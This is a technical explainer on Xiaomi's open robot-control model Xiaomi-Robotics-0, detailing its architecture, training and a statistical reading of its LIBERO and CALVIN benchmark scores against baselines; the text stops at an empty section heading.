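# Xiaomi-Robotics-0: its results on simulation benchmarks and real-robot tasks

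## The model and the scores Xiaomi reported

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is an open model for controlling robots, which the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi released on 12 February 2026. It takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", and outputs movements for a robot's arm or arms. Anyone can download its 4.7 billion parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, announced the release on the social network Weibo. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Robotics Open-Sources VLA Model Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, a trade-press article on the announcement, reported that the model had outperformed 30 competing models across three families of simulated tests named LIBERO, CALVIN and SimplerEnv. Xiaomi also ran the model on a real two-armed robot, which took Lego apart and folded towels. In August, TechNode reported that Xiaomi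 had openly released a newer model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, trained on more than 100,000 hours of recorded manipulation.

### Models that output movement

Roboticists call this kind of system a vision-language-action (VLA) model. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system that requires both images and natural-language instructions as input and directly generates control commands. The last condition excludes programs that use the instruction to choose from a set of ready-made skills.

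Because robot data is scarce, most VLA models start from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), researchers used to train a separate controller for each robot, task and environment, on datasets several orders of magnitude smaller than the web-scale collections used for language models. A VLM has already learned from the web what a towel looks like and what "on the plate" means. Further training on robot recordings teaches it to control a robot's movements, and researchers hope that its web knowledge carries over.

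Testing a model on a real robot is slow because somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt, and another laboratory with a different robot and different towels can't repeat the test exactly. In a simulator, a program resets the scene and checks success, and every laboratory can run the same tasks. Simulated tests can also be much larger: Xiaomi's CALVIN score comes from 1,000 chains of five instructions each, while its towel score comes from two half-hour sessions per model. Kadam and Parsa found that a small set of simulation suites has become the de facto standard for VLA models, while real-world tests remain specific to each laboratory and rarely allow comparison between papers. But a simulator only approximates the physics of contact and the look of a real scene, so real-robot tests are still needed to measure how well the arm does on an actual table.

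### From image to movement

*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that joins two networks. The first is Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a ready-made VLM described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Its roughly 4 billion parameters make up most of the robot model's weights. The VLM processes the current camera images and the instruction, but doesn't need to write an answer as it normally would. The second network uses the VLM's KV cache, which stores intermediate results for each piece of the input at each layer.

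That second network is a diffusion transformer, which turns random noise into a usable output over several passes. It has 16 layers and uses the cache from the VLM's last 16 layers; Cai and colleagues kept it this shallow to save computing time. It also receives the robot's proprioceptive state, meaning measurements of the robot's own body such as joint angles and gripper opening. It outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements predicted all at once. A chunk covers 10 time steps in LIBERO and CALVIN, 4 in SimplerEnv, and 30, or one second, on the real robot.

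The diffusion transformer learns to turn noise into movement by a method called flow matching. Training starts from a chunk $a$ that Xiaomi or another laboratory recorded while a robot did a task correctly. The training program draws a chunk of pure noise $\epsilon$ of the same size and mixes the two:

$$\tilde a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

The number $\tau$ sets the blend. At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is all noise, and at 0.999, the highest value in training, it is almost exactly the recording. (The program draws $\tau$ at random, with more weight on the noisy end.) The network receives the mixture and has to output a velocity: the direction and rate at which the mixture should change in order to arrive at the recording. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the squared distance between its velocity and the correct one:

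$$L(\theta) = \lVert v_\theta(o_t, l, s_t, \tilde a^{\tau}_{t:t+T}, \tau) - u(\tilde a^{\tau}_{t:t+T}, a_{t:t+T}, \tau) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the output of the network with weights $\theta$. Its inputs are the images $o_t$, the instruction $l$, the robot's state $s_t$, the noisy chunk and $\tau$. The subscript $t:t+T$ marks a chunk of $T$ steps starting at the current time $t$. The correct velocity is $u = a - \epsilon$, because under the mixing rule the mixture moves in a straight line from $\epsilon$ to $a$ as $\tau$ goes from 0 to 1.

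For example, suppose a chunk is a single number, the recorded value is 0.8, and the noise is −0.4. At $\tau = 0.25$ the mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the correct velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the network outputs 1.0, its loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and training adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next output closer to 1.2.

When the robot is working, the model has no recording to use as a target. The diffusion transformer starts from fresh noise and takes 5 flow-matching steps from $\tau = 0$ to $\tau = 1$. At each step it computes a velocity and moves the chunk in that direction. In the example, five equal steps with the correct velocity would each add 0.24, taking the value from −0.4 to 0.8.

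The network removes the noise in several steps because the same noisy mixture could have come from many different recordings, and a squared loss pushes the network towards the average of their velocities. Early on, that average blends several possible movements. It becomes more definite as the noise decreases, so the network has to recompute it along the way. More steps would follow the path more closely but take longer. The VLM has to run only once per chunk because its cache doesn't depend on $\tau$. Cai and colleagues measured 80 milliseconds to generate a whole chunk on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. During that time the robot can wait (synchronous execution) or keep moving (asynchronous execution), and Xiaomi built versions of the model for both.

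### What the model learned from

Xiaomi's robot data contains about 200 million timesteps, each consisting of the images and movement at one instant of a recording. Some of the data comes from public datasets, including DROID and MolmoAct. Xiaomi collected the rest by having people remotely control robots for 338 hours of taking Lego apart and 400 hours of folding towels.

At the robot's rate of 30 steps a second, those 738 hours would make about 80 million timesteps. If Xiaomi counted them that way, two tasks supply around two fifths of all the robot data in pre-training. Xiaomi then tested the real robot on the same two tasks. The towel score therefore measures performance on a task the model had trained on extensively, and is weak evidence of how well it would handle other items, such as a shirt.

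The other part of the training data is more than 80 million vision-language samples, which pair images with text. They cover locating objects, answering questions about a picture, writing captions, and reasoning about or planning a robot's task. Many come from general collections, but Xiaomi made others from robot recordings because the view from a camera on a robot's wrist looks very different from an ordinary photograph. For the samples on locating objects, Xiaomi cross-checked the results of three existing detection systems before accepting a label.

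Pre-training on this data had two steps. In the first, Xiaomi trained the VLM to predict action chunks while continuing to train it on text, with one vision-language sample for every six robot samples. The text training guards against catastrophic forgetting, where new training wipes out an old ability. A variant trained without vision-language data scored zero on every vision-language test.

Predicting movements is hard partly because people do the same thing in different ways. If half of the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that can output only one movement tends to choose a path in between, and the arm hits the cup. Cai and colleagues addressed this with an existing technique called Choice Policies. The VLM outputs several candidate chunks, and training corrects only the one nearest to the recorded movement, so one candidate can specialize in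 the left-hand route and another in the right. The VLM also outputs a score for each candidate and learns to match that score to the candidate's distance from the recording.

In the second step, Xiaomi froze the VLM's weights and trained the diffusion transformer from scratch on the robot data with the flow-matching loss. From then on, the candidates and their scores are no longer used. The VLM receives only the images and the instruction, and the diffusion transformer alone produces the movement. The first step can therefore affect the finished robot only through the changes it made to the VLM. Cai and colleagues report 40,000 pre-training updates of 32,768 samples each, or about 1.3 billion samples, enough to go through the robot data about six times.

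### One checkpoint for each setting

Before each test, Xiaomi trained the pre-trained model further on data from that robot or benchmark, so none of the headline scores are for the pre-trained model alone. Xiaomi calls this step post-training; other papers call it fine-tuning. For synchronous execution, Xiaomi unfroze the VLM and continued training both networks with the same loss as before. For asynchronous execution, it also made several changes to stop the model from merely copying its previous movements.

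Each round of post-training produces a separate checkpoint, or saved set of weights. Xiaomi lists six checkpoints on the model-sharing site Hugging Face: the pre-trained model, one for LIBERO, two for CALVIN and two for SimplerEnv. The real-robot tasks also needed separate post-training, with 40,000 updates for Lego and 80,000 for towels.

The seven scores in the table below come from six different sets of weights, with only the two Google Robot scores sharing a set. There is therefore no reason to expect the LIBERO checkpoint to score 4.75 on CALVIN.

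| Test | Setting | What the number is | Score | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Average over four groups of tasks | Success rate | 98.7% | LIBERO checkpoint |
| CALVIN | ABCD→D | Average length, out of 5 | 4.80 | ABCD→D checkpoint |
| CALVIN | ABC→D | Average length, out of 5 | 4.75 | ABC→D checkpoint |
| SimplerEnv | Google Robot, Visual Matching | Success rate | 85.5% | Google Robot checkpoint |
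| SimplerEnv | Google Robot, Variant Aggregation | Success rate | 74.7% | Google Robot checkpoint |
| SimplerEnv | WidowX | Success rate | 79.2% | WidowX checkpoint |
| Towel folding | Real two-armed robot | Throughput, towels per minute | 1.2 | Post-trained on towels |

A success rate is the share of episodes (single attempts at a task) that the robot completed. CALVIN's average length is the mean number of tasks, out of five in a row, that it completed before the first failure. The letters stand for simulated environments, so in ABC→D the model trains in three and is tested in a fourth it has not seen. Visual Matching uses scenes made to look like the real ones, and Variant Aggregation varies their appearance. WidowX is a second robot arm, with its own training data. On the Lego task, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 worked faster than the other models tested, but all had similar success rates.

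Xiaomi's post-training for each test is normal in this field. In their survey, Kadam and Parsa describe supervised fine-tuning on the target robot as the default. Results on different tests can also come from a single model. They cite Qwen-VLA, from May 2026, which reaches 97.9% on LIBERO and also follows route instructions in a navigation benchmark, with 59.6% success.

Xiaomi's table measures how well the same pretrained model performs on each test after further training on that test's kind of data. This is useful to anyone who wants to adapt the model to their own robot, but much less useful to someone who wants a robot to follow a new instruction with no further training. In April 2026, Xiaomi (2026) made adaptation easier by publishing the full post-training code. It also published a demonstration in which the robot, after training on 20 hours of data for the task, put three sets of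 earbuds into their charging cases in a row without a failure, though three sets are too few to measure its reliability.

### The models in the comparison

A baseline is another model whose score is listed for comparison. Gasgoo's figure of 30 matches the number of baselines in Xiaomi's simulation tables, counting each model once. LIBERO has 11 baselines, CALVIN has 7 in one setting and 11 in the other, and SimplerEnv has 11 for WidowX and 13 for the Google Robot. None of the 30 has a score in all three benchmarks. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 outperformed 30 models in the sense that it had the best average in each of several shorter lists.

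Four of the baselines matter most for judging the results:

- OpenVLA (2024) is an open model with 7 billion parameters, which learned from 970,000 robot episodes and outputs movements as discrete symbols, much as a language model outputs words. Xiaomi took its LIBERO test procedure and training data from the OpenVLA project, and OpenVLA's own LIBERO score is the lowest in the table.
- π0.5 (2025), from the American company Physical Intelligence, first predicts a short subtask in words and then computes the movement by flow matching. It has cleaned up in homes that were absent from its training data, and it is the only outside model that Xiaomi ran on its own robot.
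- FLOWER (2025), by Reuss and colleagues, is a flow-based VLA model with an emphasis on efficiency. It comes second in both CALVIN settings.
- EO-1 (2025), by Qu and colleagues, had its pre-training on sequences that interleave images, text and actions. It comes second on LIBERO and in all three SimplerEnv settings.

### How much of a score is luck

A score from a limited number of episodes contains some luck. A cup may start in an awkward spot, or the random noise at the start of a chunk may lead to a poor grasp, and a second run of the same test would give a slightly different result. The standard error is the typical size of that chance error. For a success rate $p$ over $n$ episodes it is

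$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In an invented example, one robot completes 90 of 100 episodes and a rival completes 85 of 100. For the first robot, $p$ = 0.9 and the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The rival's standard error is about 3.6 points. The standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or about 4.7 points, so the 5-point lead is barely more than one standard error. Two equally good robots would differ by at least that much in more than a quarter of such comparisons, which makes the lead weak evidence that the first robot is better. With four times as many episodes and the same percentages, the standard error would halve and the lead would be worth taking seriously.

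The formula assumes that episodes are independent and have the same chance of success, although some tasks are harder than others. It applies to success rates, so CALVIN's average length needs a different calculation. It also accounts only for random variation among test episodes, and training involves chance too. Repeating post-training on the same data would produce a somewhat different checkpoint with a somewhat different true success rate, and running more episodes with the first checkpoint cannot show how large that difference would be.

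## Reading the LIBERO score

LIBERO is a collection of household tasks for a simulated robot arm, a Franka Emika Panda. VLA papers usually report results on four groups of its tasks, called suites: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Each suite has ten tasks and each task gets 50 episodes, for a total of 2,000. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 succeeded in 98.7% of the episodes, so it failed in 26.

### Forty tasks

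Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, generated 130 tasks from templates such as "Open ...", which they took from written descriptions of everyday human activity. Forty of the tasks make up the four suites:

- In Spatial, the arm always has to put a bowl on a plate. The scene contains two identical bowls, and the instruction identifies the right one by its position, for example the bowl next to the plate.
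- In Object, the arm has to pick up a different item in each task, as in "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket".
- In Goal, the objects and their arrangement stay the same while the goal changes. One task is to turn on the stove, and another is to put the bowl on the plate.
- In Long, most tasks have two parts, such as putting a mug in the microwave and then closing the door.

A program checks the state of the simulated scene to determine whether the arm succeeded. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the drawer must be open and the bowl must be inside. An arm that opens the drawer but drops the bowl on the floor gets no partial credit, and a slow, clumsy attempt counts in full if it finishes within the time limit.

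According to *4D-VLA* (2025), each task has 50 different object layouts, one for each episode. These layouts can be very similar. In the drawer task, Liu and colleagues' example, the simulator places the bowl within a 5-centimetre square, always in the same orientation. The procedure is still in use. *PAIR* (2026), a paper from October, reports 50 episodes per task from the official starting states.

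### What Xiaomi trained on

Liu and colleagues supplied 50 demonstrations of every task, which people recorded by steering the simulated arm with a 3D mouse. Some don't complete the task when a program replays them. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024), in *OpenVLA*, therefore removed 68 of the 500 demonstrations for Spatial, 46 for Object, 72 for Goal and 121 for Long, leaving 1,693 of the original 2,000.

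Xiaomi trained one checkpoint on this filtered data from all four suites, and it predicts chunks of 10 actions. Other laboratories train a separate checkpoint for each suite, and *FocusVLA* (2026) reports on both arrangements. A shared checkpoint is trained on more data, but it has to handle forty tasks instead of ten. It is also closer to what a user would want, since users wouldn't want to change a robot's weights between tasks.

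OpenVLA-OFT, one of Xiaomi's baselines, is the OpenVLA model with a better fine-tuning recipe, which Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) developed in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*. It used a separate checkpoint for each of LIBERO's four task suites, so its 97.1% is an average across four sets of weights, while Xiaomi's 98.7% comes from a single set.

### The scores by suite

The table gives success rates in per cent for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and five of its eleven baselines, as *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* lists them.

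| Model | Average | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 97.2 |
| EO-1 | 98.2 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 94.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| FLOWER | 96.9 | 97.5 | 99.1 | 96.1 | 94.9 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 84.7 | 88.4 | 79.2 | 53.7 |

EO-1 leads on Spatial by 0.9 points and on Goal by 0.4. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 leads on Object by 0.2 points, which is one episode in 500, and on Long by 2.4. Its higher average therefore depends on Long. Over the other three suites, EO-1 averages 99.6% and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 averages 99.2%.

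Long was the obvious suite to check for a difference. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, call it the most challenging LIBERO suite and test on no other. Long is harder partly because its tasks have more parts. If a task has two parts and the arm completes each with probability $q$, it completes both with probability $q^2$. On that assumption, Xiaomi's 97.2% corresponds to 98.6% for each part, almost the same as its scores on Spatial and Goal. OpenVLA's 53.7% corresponds to only 73% for each part, well below its scores on the short tasks, so the number of parts doesn't fully explain its low score on Long. Kim, Finn and Liang recovered most of that loss by having OpenVLA predict eight actions at a time instead of one and using a faster way to compute them, which raised its score on Long from 53.7% to 86.5%. They suggest that predicting actions in chunks reduces compounding errors,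 in which a small slip takes the arm to a position unlike any in the demonstrations and makes the next slip more likely.

### 26 failures against 36

Xiaomi's failures can be worked out from the table: 6 in Spatial, none in Object, 6 in Goal and 14 in Long. EO-1's average of 98.2% would mean 36 failures in 2,000 episodes. The standard errors of the two averages are

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.987 \times 0.013}{2000}} = 0.25\% \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.982 \times 0.018}{2000}} = 0.30\%$$

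and the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{0.25^2 + 0.30^2} = 0.39$ points. Xiaomi's lead of 0.5 points is about 1.3 times that. Two equally good models would end up at least this far apart in about one comparison in five.

The lead over EO-1 may be even smaller, because EO-1's four suite scores average 98.4%, not the reported 98.2%. *EO-1* (Qu, Song and colleagues, 2025) prints the same four scores and the same average, so the mismatch didn't start with Xiaomi. Either the average or one of the suite scores must be wrong. If the suite scores are right, the gap is 0.3 points, or 0.9 standard errors.

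The number of episodes is uncertain too. A single run of 500 episodes can only give a multiple of 0.2%, and EO-1's 99.7% on Spatial is not a multiple of 0.2%. Qu and colleagues probably averaged several runs, as the OpenVLA team did with three. Xiaomi's four scores are all multiples of 0.2%, so they could have come from a single run. If EO-1's scores came from three runs, the gap would be 1.6 standard errors using EO-1's 98.2% average and 1.1 using 98.4%, which is still too small to settle which model is better.

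The evidence is stronger on Long alone, where Xiaomi-Robotics-0 failed 14 of 500 episodes and EO-1 failed 26. That gap of 2.4 points is about 1.9 standard errors, and equally good models would differ that much about one time in twenty. But with four suites to choose from, the chance of finding at least one gap that large is nearly one in five, and only Long's reputation as the hardest suite justifies singling it out. EO-1's lead on Spatial is about 1.7 standard errors by the same formula, so it deserves almost as much weight as Xiaomi's lead on Long. The formula is rough, though, when one model has only one or two failures.

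Xiaomi-Robotics-0's lead over the other models in the table is much harder to explain by luck in the test episodes. It scores 1.6 points higher than OpenVLA-OFT and 1.8 points higher than π0.5 and FLOWER, differences of between 3.5 and 4 standard errors.

Besides luck, a score can depend on how the checkpoint was chosen and which laboratory ran the test. Kim, Finn and Liang tested a checkpoint every 50,000 training updates and reported the best one. If three checkpoints each have a true success rate of 97% on a suite and their chance errors are independent, the best of the three will score about 0.6 points too high on average, which is more than Xiaomi's lead over EO-1. When Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *vla-eval*, they got 0.8 points more than the published average for π0.5 and 0.4 less for OpenVLA-OFT.

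### Why a nearly full score separates models poorly

In 2023, LIBERO scores had plenty of room to improve. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on all ten tasks of a suite together, the best scored 0.48 out of 1 on Long and 0.83 on Spatial. In *State of VLA Research at ICLR 2026*, an October 2025 review of submissions to a machine-learning conference, Moritz Reuss (2025) called the benchmark "basically solved" and a comparison of 99% with 98% "not very helpful". Reuss is the lead author of FLOWER, one of the models Xiaomi outscored four months later, but the arithmetic supports his argument.

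As models approach 100%, chance errors become smaller, but the gaps between models shrink faster. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 failed 26 times in 2,000 episodes and EO-1 failed 36 times, a 28% reduction. That gap is 0.5 points, or 1.3 standard errors. On a harder test of the same length, the same proportional improvement might be 520 failures against 720. The gap would then be 10 points, or nearly 7 standard errors, which would be clear evidence that Xiaomi-Robotics-0 was better at that test. It will be even harder to show that a later model improves on Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on LIBERO. To beat its score by two standard errors in 2,000 episodes, the later model would have to halve the number of failures to 13, and even a perfect model could lead by only 1.3 points.

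More episodes would help with this problem, and a simulator can run as many as computing time allows. They wouldn't address Reuss's other objection, that a model doesn't need large-scale pre-training to do well on LIBERO. According to Reuss, competitive scores are possible with a well-tuned Diffusion Policy, an older method that learns from robot demonstrations without starting from a VLM. Reuss gives no figures for this and acknowledges that the most cited Diffusion Policy results are worse. The one in Kim, Finn and Liang's comparison is 72.4%, so the claim needs better support.

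OpenVLA-OFT's fine-tuning recipe raised OpenVLA's LIBERO average from 76.5% to 95.3% without changing the pre-trained model. The improvement came from predicting actions in chunks and outputting them as continuous numbers instead of discrete symbols. Adding a wrist camera and measurements of the arm's own position brought the average to 97.1%. When Kim, Finn and Liang skipped OpenVLA's pre-training on robot data and fine-tuned the underlying VLM directly, the average fell by only 5.2 points. Pre-training on robot data helped, but the fine-tuning recipe and camera views made a bigger difference on this benchmark. Xiaomi's 22-point lead over the original OpenVLA is therefore a poor guide to how much better its pre-training was.

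### Familiar tasks

Liu and colleagues originally designed LIBERO to study lifelong learning. In their experiment, a robot learns the ten tasks of a suite one after another and loses access to the demonstrations of earlier tasks as it goes. They measured how well it learned each new task and how much it forgot of the old ones. The suites separate the kinds of knowledge that might carry over between tasks. Spatial, for instance, tests whether learning to find one bowl by its position helps the robot find the next.

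Xiaomi trained on all the tasks at once, as almost everyone now does. According to Reuss, 99% of models do no continual learning on LIBERO. This is a reasonable use of the tasks, but it changes what the suite names mean. A score of 98.8% on Spatial doesn't show that the model can work out a spatial relation that wasn't in its training data, because it trained on dozens of demonstrations of each of the ten tasks. Similarly, the 100% on Object covers ten items that the model had already been trained to pick up.

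The score is also weak evidence that a model understands its instructions. Liu and colleagues replaced the instructions in Long with labels such as "Task 5" and found no statistically significant difference in performance. This shows that a model can tell these tasks apart without understanding the instructions, as long as each test instruction also appeared in training. The networks they tested were much smaller and made less use of language than a modern VLA model, so the result doesn't show that Xiaomi-Robotics-0 ignores its instructions.

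Within those limits, the result is strong. After post-training on about 1,700 demonstrations, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 used a single set of weights for forty familiar tasks in simulation. Its true success rate on them is probably between 98.2% and 99.2%, and it was nearly as reliable on the two-part tasks as on the short ones. That puts it level with or slightly ahead of EO-1, the best of the other models Xiaomi chose to list. The score doesn't measure how well the model would cope with a moved camera, different lighting or a reworded instruction. Altered versions of the benchmark, such as LIBERO-Plus, test that directly.

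## Reading the CALVIN scores

CALVIN gives the robot five instructions in a row, and each task starts from the scene the previous one left, whereas every LIBERO task starts in a fresh scene. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 completed an average of 4.75 of the five tasks at a table it had not trained on, and 4.80 when the training data included that table.

### Four tables and 1,000 chains

*CALVIN* (Mees et al., 2021) has four simulated environments, A to D. Each has a Franka Emika Panda arm, the same robot as in LIBERO, at a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a button for a green light, a switch for a light bulb, and three coloured blocks. The 34 tasks include opening the drawer and turning the red block to the right. A program checks whether each task has been completed. For example, a pushed block has to slide more than 10 centimetres, and a block lifted from the table has to rise at least 5 centimetres.

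To collect the training data, three people steered the arm with a virtual-reality headset for about six hours in each environment. Their only guidance was to explore without dropping objects off the table, so they weren't demonstrating chosen tasks. A program then found stretches in which the arm had completed one of the 34 tasks and attached a written instruction to each stretch.

For the long test, Mees and colleagues built 1,000 chains of five tasks. In one chain, the arm has to open the drawer, push a block into it, take the block out, stack it on another and close the drawer. They removed impossible chains, such as those that put a block into a closed drawer, and circular ones that move the sliding door right, left and right again. The arm returns to a neutral position before each chain, so the first task can't be inferred from its pose.

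This design makes CALVIN a better test of instruction following than LIBERO. Several tasks are possible from the same scene, and the instructions for pushing the red block left and pushing the blue block left differ by a single word. The test instructions are also worded differently from those in training.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the rules of a run in *RoboSeed*. The model has 360 steps for each task, or 12 seconds at CALVIN's 30 steps a second. If it succeeds, it gets the next instruction, with the blocks, door and drawer where the last task left them. If it fails, the chain ends, and the remaining tasks count as not completed even if the robot could have done them. *RoboSeed* and *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) both use a fixed list of 1,000 chains, so a model can't get a better score by drawing easier ones.

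### What is new about table D

Both of Xiaomi's scores come from tests in environment D, which is in the training data for ABCD→D but not for ABC→D. This difference is easy to miss. For example, *EquiVLA* (2026) calls D "held-out" in a test where the training data included it.

D differs from the other three environments in its textures and in the positions of the sliding door, drawer, button and switch. The desk, robot and fixed camera are in the same place in all four. D also has the same kinds of objects and the same 34 tasks, and Mees and colleagues point out that all its elements appear in the training environments. A model that scores well on ABC→D can therefore find a familiar drawer in an unfamiliar place and colour, but the score doesn't measure how well it handles new kinds of objects or new tasks.

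### From five success rates to one score

Papers report the share of chains in which the robot completed at least one task, at least two, and so on up to five. The average length is the sum of those five shares. If $C_k$ is the share of chains with at least $k$ tasks completed, then

$$\text{average length} = C_1 + C_2 + C_3 + C_4 + C_5$$

This works because a chain of three completed tasks adds one to each of the counts for "at least one", "at least two" and "at least three", for a total of three. For Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on ABC→D, the sum is 1.000 + 0.983 + 0.960 + 0.926 + 0.881 = 4.75.

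The table gives these rates, in per cent, from *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* for Xiaomi's model and the two best baselines. The last column is the sum of the five rates. FLOWER has about 950 million parameters, a fifth as many as Xiaomi's model. UniVLA has 8.5 billion and, according to Reuss, processes images, text and actions as one stream of discrete symbols.

| Setting | Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Printed average | Sum |
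|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC→D | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.0 | 92.6 | 88.1 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| ABC→D | FLOWER | 99.4 | 95.8 | 90.7 | 84.9 | 77.8 | 4.53 | 4.49 |
| ABC→D | UniVLA | 98.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 | 82.8 | 75.1 | 4.41 | 4.41 |
| ABCD→D | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 99.7 | 98.0 | 96.7 | 94.2 | 91.8 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| ABCD→D | FLOWER | 99.2 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 92.3 | 88.3 | 4.67 | 4.74 |
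| ABCD→D | UniVLA | 98.5 | 96.1 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 85.1 | 4.63 | 4.63 |

### Why later tasks fail more often

The in-a-row rates can't rise along the chain, since a robot can't complete three tasks without completing two. Dividing each rate by the one before it shows whether later tasks are harder for the model. On ABC→D, for example, the model reached the third task in 983 chains and completed it in 960 of them, or 97.7%.

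| Task in the chain | Chains that reached it | Failures | Xiaomi-Robotics-0's success rate | FLOWER's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 17 | 98.3% | 96.4% |
| 3 | 983 | 23 | 97.7% | 94.7% |
| 4 | 960 | 34 | 96.5% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 926 | 45 | 95.1% | 91.6% |

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 fails more often on later tasks. Its failure rate rises from 1.7% on the second task to 4.9% on the fifth, a difference of almost four standard errors. If anything, this understates the decline in performance, because only chains with no earlier failures reach the fifth task.

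One possible cause is how earlier tasks leave the arm and blocks. The arm begins its first task from a neutral position, but may begin its fifth with the gripper in a corner and a block at an odd angle. The mix of tasks also changes along the chain. For example, a chain can't begin with placing a block in the drawer, because the arm must already be holding one.

Some tasks are much harder than others. When Ma and colleagues trained a different model, ABot-M0, on all four environments, it succeeded in only 46% of its attempts at the six tasks that involve pushing a block left or right, against 94% for all other tasks. Those six accounted for more than half of its failures. Xiaomi reports no breakdown by task, so it's unclear whether its model has the same weakness.

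When the training data included D, Xiaomi-Robotics-0's success rate fell only from 98.3% on the second task to 97.5% on the fifth. The list of chains is the same in both settings, so the order of the tasks can't be the whole explanation for the steeper decline on ABC→D. Perhaps a cluttered scene is harder to handle when the table is also unfamiliar, or perhaps the tasks that tend to come late are affected most by a change of table. The totals aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

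If a model improves equally on every task, its in-a-row rate can still rise most at the fifth task, so a larger gain there doesn't show that the model has become better at long chains in particular. *EquiVLA* reports that its method raised the share of full chains from 48.5% to 64.3%, the largest gain at any position, and suggests that the method reduces the build-up of errors. But raising the success rate of every task from 86.5% to 91.5% would also add about 16 points at the fifth task, and only 5 at the first, with no change in how errors build up.

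### Two averages that don't add up

The sum is also a quick check on a table of results. In 18 of the 20 rows in Xiaomi's CALVIN table, the printed average matches the sum to within about 0.01. The other two rows are both FLOWER's. Its rates add up to 4.49 on ABC→D, where the table lists 4.53, and to 4.74 on ABCD→D, where the table lists 4.67.

Xiaomi copied these numbers correctly. *FLOWER* (Reuss, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the same rates and the same averages, with a margin of ±0.04 on each average. One explanation for the mismatch between the rates and the averages is that the averages come from several training runs and the rates from only one of them, in which case both would be correct.

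The ABCD→D row looks more like a misprint, because 96.9% appears in it twice. If both entries are right, all 969 chains that reached the third task completed it, but 46 then failed at the fourth. Correcting the third rate alone wouldn't make the rates add up to the reported average. The third rate can't be lower than the fourth, which is 92.3%, and even at that minimum the sum would be 4.69. Another rate or the average itself must also be wrong, unless the rates and the average come from different runs.

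Two later papers tested FLOWER on ABC→D, and both got 4.51. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) reran it as part of a study of how many steps flow-matching models need. *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) used it as a baseline on 1,000 chains, with one extra reset during each chain. FLOWER's true score is therefore probably close to 4.5, and it matters little which of the two figures a reader uses.

Xiaomi's text adds a third figure by describing an improvement "from 4.54 to 4.75" on ABC→D. Its own table and FLOWER's abstract both give 4.53 for FLOWER, so the 4.54 is probably a slip. It makes Xiaomi's lead look 0.01 smaller.

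### How large the lead is

On ABC→D, 119 of Xiaomi-Robotics-0's 1,000 chains broke before the end, against 222 for FLOWER and 249 for UniVLA. The standard errors of the shares of full chains for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and FLOWER are

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.881 \times 0.119}{1000}} = 1.0\% \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.778 \times 0.222}{1000}} = 1.3\%$$

and the standard error of the gap is about 1.7 points. Xiaomi's lead of 10.3 points is about six times that, so luck in the test runs can't explain it. *When One Step Is Enough* also tested both models itself, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 got 4.73 against FLOWER's 4.51, almost the same gap as in Xiaomi's table.

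The CALVIN result is much stronger evidence than Xiaomi's narrow lead on LIBERO, partly because of the number of attempts. The 1,000 chains contain up to 5,000 tasks, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 reached 4,869 of them. It failed 2.4% of the tasks it attempted, while FLOWER failed 4.7%. That gap of 2.3 points per task grows to 10 points over a chain of five.

On ABCD→D, the lead is less certain because FLOWER's printed average doesn't match its success rates. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is ahead by 0.13 (about 3.7 standard errors) if the average is right, but by only 0.07 (about 1.9 standard errors) if the rates are. The lead over UniVLA is clearer. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 completed 6.7 percentage points more of the full chains, a difference of nearly five standard errors. But UniVLA's score also depends on the source. *Unified Diffusion VLA* (2025) lists a version of UniVLA, marked with an asterisk, at 4.26 on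 ABCD→D. Xiaomi used the higher score of 4.63, which makes its own model's lead smaller.

The CALVIN results don't show why Xiaomi-Robotics-0 leads. FLOWER reached 4.44 on ABC→D without any pre-training on robot data, so most of a good CALVIN score can come from a ready-made VLM and CALVIN's own recordings. Xiaomi's paper has no comparable result for its own model. The model's lead could be due to its larger VLM, the 200 million timesteps of robot data, or the details of post-training.

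### 4.75 against 4.80

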